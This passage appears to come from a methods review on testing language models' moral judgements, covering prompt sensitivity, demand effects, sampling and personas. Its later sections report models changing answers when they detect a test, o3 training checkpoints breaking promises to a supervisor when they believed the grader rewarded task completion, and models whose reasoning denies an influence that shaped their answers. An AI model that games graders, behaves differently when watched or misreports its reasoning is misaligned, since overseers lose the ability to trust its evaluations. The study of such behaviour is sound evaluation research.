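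Every configuration had at least one effect whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Huang estimated about a dozen effects for each configuration without correcting for multiple tests, so some of these results could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain effects as large as −.70 and .42. The newest models in the study were not consistently the most stable, so researchers can't assume that models released since Llama 2 no longer have the problem.

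A small effect can also mean that the dilemmas were too easy. Format mattered most when a model was nearly indifferent between the options and hardly at all when it strongly favoured one. Gemini 3 Flash was close to indifferent on only three of 18 dilemmas, so its small total effect is weak evidence of how it would respond to harder ones. GPT-5.4 mini was close to indifferent on 17, yet its yes-no answers barely changed, which is much better evidence of stability. With neutral labels, however, it too favoured affirmative answers (.22).

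Reasoning before answering helps in some cases. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's total effect .70 points closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the effect of position, but the effect of the word remained. Researchers also need to check that the model reasoned. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning from Sonnet 4.6, the model produced none on 96.5% of calls.

Whether models reason before or after answering also matters. Lee and colleagues found that omission bias fell on average when models reasoned or stated a moral principle before answering, but rose when they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it. Some of the improvement was misleading, because models also became more likely to recommend action in both versions of a scenario, which is just as inconsistent.

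Researchers can avoid answer labels by letting the model write freely. Röttger and colleagues made an early case for this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), arguing that people don't normally ask chatbots for opinions through multiple-choice questionnaires. According to Oh and Demberg's summary of the results, a model could give one answer when asked directly whether it supports something and a different one when asked an open question about how to handle it.

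Huang's results suggest that, at least for familiar dilemmas like those tested, free text can reveal a fairly stable position in a model whose yes-no answers contradict each other. Models described in their own words what they would do, and two other models classified the decisions. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the responses, and they agreed on 99.3% of those they both scored. The decisions also matched the models' ratings of the same options on numerical scales, with a median correlation of .87.

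### Whether the comparison with people is fair

People are also sensitive to the form of a question. Survey researchers estimate that the tendency to agree with any statement changes answers by around 10%, so they have long varied the order and wording of questions. Some researchers nevertheless keep the original human format when they test models. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, for example, used the exact wording, options and scales from earlier human studies to make the results directly comparable, while acknowledging that models may favour certain labels or positions. But using the same format does not ensure measurement invariance, because the format could shift people's answers by 5 points and a model's by 30. Researchers can keep the original version for comparison and add a reversed one for both people and models.

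Scoring methods may also exaggerate prompt sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They attribute much of the apparent sensitivity to scoring that compares the probabilities of fixed answers, or that matches text so rigidly that a correct answer in different words counts as wrong. Researchers therefore have good reason to read the replies before concluding that a model's choice has changed. Scoring errors can't explain Llama 2's move to (B), though, because the program read those answers correctly and the model had chosen a different group of people.

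### Items and templates as samples

Herbert Clark described a related statistical mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Psychologists tested a few dozen words and treated the participants, but not the words, as a sample from a larger population. Their results might therefore hold for new people reading the same words but not for new words. When a vignette experiment is ported to a language model, the vignettes are a sample of the situations the researcher is interested in. The templates, meaning the instructions, labels and response formats around each vignette, are a sample of the ways to ask about those situations. A claim that a model cares about fairness is supposed to hold for other vignettes and other templates.

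To separate the sources of variation, researchers can give every item to every model under every template and repeat each combination several times. Differences between repeats come from random sampling of the model's output. Differences between templates, once averaged over items and repeats, come mainly from the templates, and the same reasoning applies to items and models. A mixed-effects model, a regression that treats items and templates as random samples, estimates all these variances together. For one model, the variance of its mean score is approximately:

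σ²(item)/I + σ²(template)/T + σ²(item × template)/(IT) + σ²(sampling)/(ITR)

Here I is the number of items, T the number of templates and R the number of repeats. The third term covers templates that affect some items more than others. Suppose the four variances on a seven-point scale are 1.00, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.50. Each of the following designs uses 2,500 answers:

| Design | Variance from items | From templates | From their interaction | From sampling | Standard error |
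|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 items, 1 template, 100 repeats | .0400 | .1600 | .0096 | .0002 | .46 |
| 25 items, 10 templates, 10 repeats | .0400 | .0160 | .0010 | .0002 | .24 |
| 100 items, 25 templates, 1 repeat | .0100 | .0064 | .0001 | .0002 | .13 |

Treating the 2,500 answers in the first design as independent would give a standard error of about .03, when the correct figure is .46. The 100 repeats make the sampling variance negligible but provide no information about other items or templates. Huang accounts for this by treating the dilemma as the unit of analysis, so each confidence interval depends on at most 18 dilemmas, despite the 1.35 million answers.

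When two models answer the same items under the same templates, anything that affects both equally cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the extent to which a template affects one model more than the other, and this can be large. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, re-examined a claim that reasoning models are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" With about 100 answers per prompt, the percentages of "yes" were:

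| Prompt | GPT-4o | o3, a reasoning model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 86 | 72 |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14 | 94 | 80 |
| Full description of the scenario | 100 | 94 | −6 |
| "Is it morally permissible?" | 99 | 97 | −2 |

With the original prompt alone, the difference is 72 points, with a standard error of about 5. If the four prompts are treated as a sample of possible prompts, the average difference is 36 points with a standard error of about 23, which is compatible with no difference. GPT-4o's low figures came mostly from refusals and unclear answers, which made up about 70% of its replies to the first two prompts. The last prompt doesn't mean exactly the same thing as the first, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. But the full description changed GPT-4o's answers just as much.

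The date of testing can matter as well. Himmelreich gave the original prompt to the same version of GPT-4o twice, nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. The drop is too large to be sampling error. A change in OpenAI's safety filters may have caused it, but Himmelreich could not confirm this. Researchers who collect all their answers on one day can't detect such changes.

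Some features of a template, such as the order of two options, have so few versions that researchers can use all of them equally often instead of sampling. Wording is harder, because there is no list of all reasonable templates to draw from at random. Himmelreich chose his four prompts to test particular suspicions, so even the standard error of 23 points is only a rough guide to how the two models would differ under other wordings.

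## Cues about what the tester wants

Participants can also infer from a study's wording and set-up what the experimenter hopes to find, and some of them try to provide it. Psychologists call these cues demand characteristics. Language models can pick up such cues too, and part of their training adjusts their answers to earn higher scores.

### Good subjects

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes informal trials of how much people will do for an experimenter. Some acquaintances agreed to do a favour, and others agreed to take part in a brief experiment. When both groups were then asked to do five push-ups, the first typically asked "Why?" and the second "Where?" Other volunteers were given about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told to keep working until the experimenter returned. After five and a half hours, the experimenter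 gave up. Volunteers continued for hours even when a card told them to tear up each finished sheet. Afterwards they said they had thought the task was an endurance test or something similar.

Each group had only three or four people, but the trials illustrate Orne's main argument. Participants want the study to succeed and want to be "good subjects", so they try to work out the hypothesis and support it, largely without realising it. Their cues include campus rumours, the laboratory and the procedure itself. Anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the experimenter expects a change. Orne also suspected that cues influence people most when they are not too obvious. A participant who becomes fully aware of the experimenter's expectations may lean the other way in order to be honest, so cues can hide an effect as well as create one.

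de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, found a way to limit how large these effects could be. Researchers deliberately signal to some participants that they hope for high answers, and to others that they hope for low ones. Suppose the two groups' average ratings are 4.4 and 4.2. If people move towards what they think the researchers want, and the ordinary study's cues are no stronger than these signals, then the answer people would give without any demand lies between 4.2 and 4.4. So does the answer they give in the ordinary study, which means that demand has shifted it by at most 0.2.

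De Quidt and colleagues tested around 19,000 people on 11 standard tasks, and their bounds on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which suggests that typical demand effects in people are modest. The personal-force effect in Greene and colleagues' footbridge vignettes was about 0.4 standard deviations. If the bounds were equally narrow there, demand could account for at most 0.26 of that 0.4, and only if it shifted the two groups in opposite directions by the full 0.13 each. But the tasks were laboratory games, and sensitivity to demand varied with the task, the participant pool and how attentive participants were. The average may not hold for moral vignettes, and there is even less reason to expect it to hold for language models, whose developers train them to do what a prompt asks.

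### Four tendencies that look alike

At least four tendencies in a language model can produce something like a demand effect. Suppose a vignette describes a nurse who reports a colleague for stealing painkillers, and the model rates how right she was:

| Tendency | What the rating follows | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving socially approved answers | What most people would admire | Present the vignette alone, then as part of a survey of moral character |
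| Agreeing with the user | What this user thinks | Have the user praise the nurse, criticise her, or give no opinion |
| Detecting a test | Whether the situation looks staged | Keep the question the same and change only how realistic the setting looks |
| Seeking a grader's approval | What the model believes will score well | Change the model's beliefs about the grader while the user or developer wants the opposite |

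If the public, the user and the grader would all approve of the nurse, a high rating fits every row of the table, and it also fits a model that judges her to be right. Researchers therefore need cases where these influences conflict.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) treats agreement with the user, often called sycophancy, as a close relative of social desirability. Sycophancy shifts answers toward what one person would approve of, while social desirability shifts them toward broad norms. If the user criticises the nurse, sycophancy should lower the rating and social desirability should not. But a low rating isn't enough to establish sycophancy, because the model might have given the same rating without the criticism. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) makes this point and calls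 for a version of each scenario without social pressure, so that researchers can measure the shift.

A model that suspects it is being tested might become more cautious, give the conventional answer or carry on as before, depending on what it thinks the test rewards. Knowing that a model has detected a test is therefore not enough to predict how its answers will change.

### Socially approved answers

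In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, with a new session for each batch. As the batches grew from one item to 20, GPT-4's answers moved towards the more desirable end of all five traits. Its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, about nine times the average demand bound in people, though the two figures come from very different tasks.

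Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift towards desirable answers to models recognising that someone is evaluating their personality. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answer to a single item about as much as showing it five items at once. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, while reversing all of them cut the shift by about half. A tendency to agree can't explain the remaining shift, because agreeing with reversed items would lower most of the desirable scores.

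The single-item scores may not be a more accurate baseline. Four of GPT-4's five scores were within about 0.3 points of the middle of the scale, which is also where a model's scores might fall if it was unclear whose personality the question was about. A longer list of items, or the name of the survey, could prompt the model to answer as a person would. The shift in scores would then reflect both taking on a human role and trying to look good in it.

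Okada and colleagues found that recent models can slant their answers to make a good impression. They gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of 50 invented people and asked them to answer as each person, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, scores moved in the desirable direction under the second instruction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. The researchers then paired equally desirable statements about different traits and asked which described the person better. With this format, only four of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. The paired format recovered the invented personalities somewhat less well, perhaps because it collected only half as many answers.

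An instruction to make a good impression shows what a model can do when asked, which may be more than it does unprompted. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a subtler cue. It asks models whether flattering or unflattering statements are true of them, and in one condition also tells them that their answers will be public and traceable to them.

Researchers could adapt the paired format to moral vignettes by asking a model which of two acts is worse, using pairs that people condemn equally. The model then couldn't look virtuous merely by condemning everything. But its choices would show only how it ranks concerns against each other, not how much it cares about any one of them, such as fairness.

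### Telling a model that it is being tested

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a bias when the prompt announces an evaluation. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of an odd quantity, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet with a friend, under which they will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A second version of the prompt swaps the causes.

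The threshold is the median estimate the same model gave without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. If P is the share of estimates on the good side, averaged over both versions, then:

bias = 2(P − 0.5)

The bias was about 0.8 in Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning that about 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. It was 0.16 in GPT-5.6. Betley and colleagues attribute the bias to the models' preference for morally good outcomes. To check for sycophancy, they also ran a version in which the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, but by less, so sycophancy may explain part of the original effect.

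The researchers then repeated the task with some of the models and opened each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The bias shrank in almost all of them. It was close to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 and negative in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which now favoured the bad cause. Betley and colleagues argue that suspicion of a test is therefore unlikely to have caused the original bias, because a model that already believed it was being tested should not have changed its answers when told so. This is good reason to doubt that the models had fully recognised the test, but a model with a faint suspicion could still have changed its answers because the note made it more certain.

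The note also said that the test was about behaviour, which makes the bet look like a trap. The models may have responded to this hint about what the tester wanted, and Gemini's reversal resembles the overcorrection that Orne expected from participants who work out what a study is testing. In either case, an evaluation that is recognisable as a test could badly understate how much a model's preferences affect its answers in ordinary use.

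### Beliefs about the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores the model's outputs. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by giving models false beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing what OpenAI's grader and leadership each wanted. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means and the leadership demanded honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The two authorities had to conflict because a model that learned only that the grader liked a certain style of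 code might infer that users liked it too and adopt it for their sake.

Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool. They could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

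| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept 91% of its promises, so someone who tested only that copy might have called it trustworthy.

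Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified that authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. In the o3 run, the model increasingly sided with the grader on questions of coding style as training went on, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. Its preferences between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

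These results come from unfinished versions of o3, so they do not describe the released model. They also concern coding. One set of tasks combined coding with a moral dilemma, but the growth there was smaller and the evidence was mixed. Even in those tasks, the researchers scored code style, so the result does not measure how much a belief about the grader would change a moral rating.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

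A model has evaluation awareness when it detects that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Researchers look for this in the model's text, in its answers to later questions, and in its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt.

Researchers usually measure stated suspicion by having another model read the reasoning and the reply. Betley and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7, on which any explicit mention of a possible test scores at least 4. Many models wrote that the user was trying to manipulate their estimate, but this typically scored only 2, so a model could identify the manipulation without being counted as aware of a test. The result also depends on whether researchers can read the full reasoning or only a summary. For Claude Opus 4.8, 5.1% of the full reasoning texts scored at least 4, compared with 2.6% of the summaries.

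Orne recommended asking human participants afterwards whether they had guessed the hypothesis, but he warned of a "pact of ignorance". Participants avoid admitting a guess because it may disqualify their data, and experimenters avoid pressing them because they do not want to lose that data. A model has no data to protect, but a question such as "Was this a test?" can suggest the answer. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by asking the same question about genuine conversations. Even a correct answer shows only that the model can recognise the test when prompted. The models that named published experiments, for example, did not match the human results any better as a result.

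An internal probe measures a pattern in a model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. At the best layer of each model, the scores separated real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. This means the probe would correctly rank a randomly chosen prompt of each kind more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

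When Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses per model to the honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model suspected a test. Prompts with more test-like activations were hardly more likely to produce a statement of suspicion. The correlation was below .19 in every model and layer, and for most models it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction in the activations.

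The disagreement has several possible causes. A network can encode a distinction without using it, or use it without that showing in the text it produces. The probe may also respond to something other than testing, since benchmark questions differ from real conversations in topic and style. A high correlation was also unlikely because all the prompts came from one benchmark and almost all the responses scored zero. However, the direction does have some connection with what models write, since statements of suspicion became more common when the researchers pushed the activations of several models towards the test-like end.

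For these reasons, a model's silence about being tested is poor evidence that it is unaware of the test. Højmark and colleagues cite supporting findings from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs that the model was representing a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

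Models also leave out other influences when they explain their answers. In the giraffe task, Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet while revising their estimates until they fell on the favorable side of the threshold. If their reasoning can omit or deny the effect of a bet that the prompt describes openly, it can also omit a suspicion. A suspicion that a model does state may not have changed its answer, and checking whether it did requires a comparison with a prompt that did not arouse it.

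### When one change implies others

A prompt can also distort a model's answers without revealing what the tester wants. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed that changing one detail in a prompt can change how a model fills in others. They gave GPT-4o mini 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price, and asked it to fill in missing details. When a product's price was higher, the model also gave higher values for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired.

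These are sensible guesses about real shops, where a high price often means that everything nearby is expensive. In an experiment they distort the result. Suppose the share of customers who buy a drink falls by 10 percentage points for each extra dollar it costs, and rises by 8 points for each extra dollar a rival drink costs. If the model assumes that the rival's price rises by 75 cents whenever the drink's price rises by a dollar, the share of simulated customers who buy will fall by only:

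10 − (8 × 0.75) = 4 points per dollar

In the notation of causal inference, the researcher wants P(purchase | do(price)), the probability of a purchase when someone sets the price. The model may instead estimate P(purchase | price), the probability when the price happens to be at that level. When Gui and Toubia asked about 1,000 people in the United States whether they would buy the products, demand fell as prices rose, but GPT-4o mini's simulated demand first rose and then fell.

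Filling in the missing details creates a new problem by drawing attention to them. When the prompt stated the price of a drink that competed with Coca-Cola, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Few real shoppers compare prices so strictly. Adding personal details about the customers made the predictions more accurate at first, but adding more made them less accurate.

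Gui and Toubia's preferred solution is to tell the model that the researchers chose the price at random. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. Their revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, which may explain part of the improvement. The expert role suits a company that wants to forecast sales, but in a study of a model's own values, the model would predict other people's judgements instead of giving its own.

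Moral vignettes invite similar inferences. If a researcher raises the amount a clerk steals from $10 to $10,000, a model may assume that the clerk planned the theft or had stolen before, and condemn the assumed plan as much as the amount. Human readers also have to imagine the clerk. In a price survey, by contrast, shoppers can remember what a drink cost last week, and the price in the survey does not change that memory. Vignette comparisons between people and models are therefore misleading mainly when the two assume different details. Researchers can find these differences by asking both to supply the missing details.

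### Which human remedies carry over

Blinding, which keeps participants from knowing the hypothesis or the other conditions, works less well for models than for people. Models can often guess the aim anyway, as the PIMMUR audit found, and when the prompt is blinded they can infer different background facts from each version, as Gui and Toubia found. Revealing the design can also change the answers. In Bose's study, naming the conformity experiment was enough to make a model conform. A reasonable compromise is to hide the hypothesis but state the few facts that a model would otherwise infer differently in each version, then check that stating them hasn't made them the focus of the answer.

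Cover stories were already becoming less effective in Orne's time, because students knew that psychologists used deception and distrusted even the honest ones. One student said, "Psychologists always lie!" Language models have also been trained on accounts of such deceptions. When Højmark and colleagues stated in a prompt that the grader and the users wanted different things, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and submitted code in the style that users preferred. Models can also mistake a real system for a simulation, so researchers have to measure whether a model believes the story, and different measures often give conflicting results.

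Giving one item per session works better with models than with people, because a person remembers earlier vignettes, while a model in a new session has no record of them unless the software supplies it. This removes the cue from seeing many similar questions together, but it doesn't help when a vignette is recognisable by itself, such as the footbridge dilemma. It also makes the comparison with people less exact if the people read all the vignettes in one sitting. In Gui and Toubia's study, each person answered 40 questions in a row, while the model answered each one separately.

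Researchers can easily give a model opposed demand signals, with one prompt saying that they expect harsh ratings and another that they expect lenient ones. But de Quidt and colleagues' bounds depend on participants moving towards the wish they perceive. A model that suspects a trap may move away from it, and one that treats the wish as an instruction may move so far that the bounds include almost every possible rating. Researchers should therefore also collect ratings without a signal. If the average of these falls outside the range between the two signalled averages, the bounds are invalid. Instilling beliefs about what the researchers want through training, as Højmark and colleagues did, avoids putting a suspicious statement in the prompt, but outside researchers seldom have permission to retrain the leading commercial models.

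## Who counts as the sample

Every answer in 500 separate sessions with a language model comes from the same trained network, so the sessions should not be counted as 500 participants. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes repeated answers to one prompt as draws from the model's output distribution, meaning its possible replies and their probabilities. These answers show how one model responds to one prompt, but they can't show how opinions differ in a population.

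### What 500 answers are worth

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they question many pupils from the same school. Pupils at one school tend to resemble each other, so each extra pupil adds less information than a pupil from a new school would. The effective sample size is the number of independent respondents that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

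Here n is the number of answers and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two answers from the same source, which equals the share of the total variance that lies between sources. A second answer from the same source is as informative as one from a new source if ρ is 0, and adds nothing if ρ is 1. With 500 answers and ρ = .9, the result is 500/450.1, or about 1.1 independent participants. Ten answers would give almost as many (1.10), and no number of answers could give more than 1/ρ.

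Even 1.1 is too high if the researcher wants to generalise to people, because the formula assumes that the source was drawn at random from the population of interest, and a language model was not. Researchers also cannot estimate ρ from a single model, because that requires repeated answers from several sources.

The 500 answers can still be used to estimate how often this model gives a particular reply to this prompt, because for this purpose separate sessions are independent draws. If the model approves of pushing the man in 30% of them, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. A larger sample is also more likely to include rare replies. A reply with a probability of 1% has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 20 answers and a 99% chance in 500. This matters if a deployed model will be asked the same kind of question thousands of times. The estimates apply only to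 the vignette and template used.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning studies around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than replies. It also warns against using a model's replies to decide how many people to recruit. The sample size needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the variance of the answers, so if a model's standard deviation is a quarter of people's, a sample size calculated from its replies will be a sixteenth of what the study needs.

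### Answers that vary too little

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave an early demonstration of low variance in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. They ran 14 studies from a large replication project on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each at a temperature of 1. In six of the studies, the model gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99% of runs. It called pushing the man off the footbridge impermissible in all 1,030 runs, whereas 17% of the people in the replication project had called it permissible. When the researchers told the model to answer as people with randomly chosen ages, races, religions and education, it still called the push impermissible in all 982 runs.

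A model can give the same answer in almost every run and still change it when the options are reordered. Asked about its politics, GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, it again picked the last one, which was now strongly liberal, in 99.3% of runs.

Low variance also inflates standardised effect sizes, which divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. A difference of half a point is an effect of 0.33 if the standard deviation is 1.5, and an effect of 5 if it is 0.1. In a study of how generous different gifts seem, the effect was 0.78 in people and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. Researchers who compare models with people should therefore also report the difference in scale points.

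Training with human feedback reduces the diversity of models' outputs, so it may be partly responsible for the low variance in simulated surveys. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) points out that the reduced diversity makes this training a plausible cause but does not establish that it is one.

Whether low variance is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. It counts heavily against using a model as a substitute for a human sample. But it could support a claim that the model is aligned, since a developer may want a model to refuse every time someone asks it to help with a killing.

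### Asking how people would answer

Models contain more information about human disagreement than their repeated answers show. Dillion and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of using a model to estimate the spread of people's ratings of the 144 scenarios. One was to ask for a rating 500 times. Another was to ask once what share of participants would choose each point on the scale. A third was to ask for the average and standard deviation of people's ratings, which the researchers used to build a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale.

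The table shows the share of answers that would have to move to a different point on the scale for the model's distribution to match the human one, so lower is better:

| Model | 500 repeated ratings | Estimated shares | Estimated average and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .65 | .47 | .32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .61 | .38 | .34 |
| GPT-5 | .54 | .27 | .30 |
| Qwen-3-32B | .63 | .55 | .37 |

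Asking for estimates did not always help. The estimated shares from GPT-3.5 and Qwen were worse than repeated ratings on a measure that also counts how far each answer would have to move.

The repeated prompt also asked the model how ethical the act was, while the other prompts asked what participants would say. A second experiment removed most of this difference. It used 36 survey questions about family life from 32 countries, and the repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. Repeated sampling still did worst. For the pooled international sample, GPT-4.1's distance from the human distribution was .52 with repeated sampling and .13 when it estimated the share of participants giving each answer. A model that can correctly estimate that 60% of people agree with a statement may still answer "agree" nearly every time it is told to answer as one of them.

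The survey data came out after both tested models' training cutoffs, although the models may have learned from earlier rounds of the survey.

A model's estimates of how participants would respond measure its knowledge of people, not its own values. A correct prediction that a fifth of participants would approve of a lie does not show whether the model itself approves.

### Personas

Many researchers try to create variation by giving the model a persona, a description of the person it should answer as. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Argyle and colleagues showed that models given demographic descriptions could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys, while Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers could misrepresent the variation within and between groups.

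Dillion and colleagues tested personas against real individuals by giving Llama 3.3 70B the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area of 16,000 survey participants. The model's answers correlated at .28 with those of the matching participants, which accounts for about 8% of the variance. For the pooled distribution, personas scored .37 (lower is better), compared with .55 for repeated sampling and .24 for asking the model for the share of each answer. Predictions for individuals were most accurate in Iceland, Germany and the Netherlands, and least accurate in South Africa, the Philippines and Thailand.

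Demographics don't determine most of a person's opinions. If 55% of retired rural women support a policy, about 55 of 100 personas with that description should support it, but a model may make all 100 support it. The group then looks more uniform than it is, and more different from other groups. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) adds that models sometimes portray marginalised groups the way outsiders imagine them. Richer descriptions can help. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, personas that included a person's other survey answers varied more on all four scales than personas with demographics alone.

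A persona can also obscure the effect that the researcher meant to study. Bose adapted an experiment on reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. A scripted partner either did the model an unrequested favour or did not, and then asked for something costly. With the warm, cooperative persona from the conformity experiment, the model agreed every time. When the prompt described the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, it almost never agreed. The favour made no difference with either persona, because compliance was already at its maximum or minimum. A researcher who tested only the warm persona, and only with the favour, would have seen 100% compliance and might have attributed it to reciprocity.

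The sceptical persona even reversed gpt-oss-120B's framing effect, which went from 0.62 to −0.32 in the named, textbook version.

A model prompted without a persona still answers as the assistant its developer trained it to be, and companies that deploy it usually add instructions of their own. That default character can be fairly stable. Lin cites a study in which GPT-3.5's personality scores changed little over about four months, although assigned personalities shifted them easily. An alignment test should therefore test the character that people will meet. For the hospital with the waiting list, that means the model with the hospital's own instructions. Other characters matter if users can switch to them, because a model that is fair by default may stop being fair when a user tells it to play a ruthless administrator. Averaging over hundreds of random biographies doesn't measure how the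 deployed character behaves or how that behavior changes when a user assigns it another character.

### A population of one

Some experiments can't work with repeated answers from one model. In studies of the false-consensus effect, people make a choice and then estimate how many others would choose the same. They typically overestimate that number. When Bose adapted this experiment for a language model, the "others" were further runs of the same model. Suppose 95% of runs choose the same option and the model estimates that 80% of people would. Under the scoring rule, this is a 15-point underestimate, although 80% might be a sensible estimate for people.

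The actual results followed this pattern, with underestimates of 3.8 to 18.5 points in every condition. Bose treats the underestimates as an artefact and excludes them from the main results. Comparing the estimates with the choices of a separate group, such as a human sample, would fix the problem. The same problem affects any score that depends on how the respondents are distributed, including ratings relative to the group average.

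### Refusals as selection

Refusals change the sample in a different way, by removing some answers and keeping others. In the minimal-group experiment, people join groups on a trivial basis, such as preferring the painter Klee to Kandinsky, and then tend to give their own group more when dividing points. Bose's counterfactual version used nonsense groups assigned by a coin flip. The percentages below show how often gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points:

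| Version | No persona | Warm persona | Sceptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters, study unnamed | 14.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Painters, study named | 23.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Coin flip, study unnamed | 19.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Coin flip, study named | 10.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

When the study was named and the textbook groups were used, refusal rates ranged from 1.9% to 23.8% depending on the persona. Naming the study increased refusals with the painters and reduced them with the coin flip, perhaps because the label made it clearer that the invented groups were harmless. Bose nearly missed these refusals because the program that sorted the replies searched for straight apostrophes and filed the refusals, which contained curly ones, as formatting errors.

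Unequal refusals can create a difference between conditions where none exists. Let r be the refusal rate, A the average score of the runs that answered, and R the average that the other runs would have produced if they had answered. The average over all runs would be (1 − r)A + rR, so using A alone introduces an error of:

r(A − R)

Suppose favouritism runs from −1 to 1 and would average .30 with or without a persona if the model answered every run, and that the runs it refuses would have averaged .60. If 24% of runs end in refusal without the persona, the rest average .21. If 2% do with it, the rest average .29. The persona appears to increase favouritism by almost half, although it only made the model more willing to answer.

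The value of R is unknown, but researchers can calculate the average twice, once with every missing score set to −1 and once with every missing score set to 1. In the example, the average ranges from −.08 to .40 without the persona and from .27 to .31 with it, so the apparent increase could be a decrease. For an alignment claim, refusals are worth reporting in their own column anyway, because declining to favour one group over another may be the most relevant thing the model did.

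### The case against replacing participants

Dillion and colleagues (2023) suggested using models to develop hypotheses, try out test items and corroborate human data. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (*AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, 2023) reply that none of these uses replaces participants, because developing hypotheses doesn't require them and a model can corroborate human data only after people have taken part. They also argue that models understand text too well to show which items would confuse people. This last objection is now weaker, because GPT-5 predicted people's confusion ratings well in the 2026 rewording experiment.

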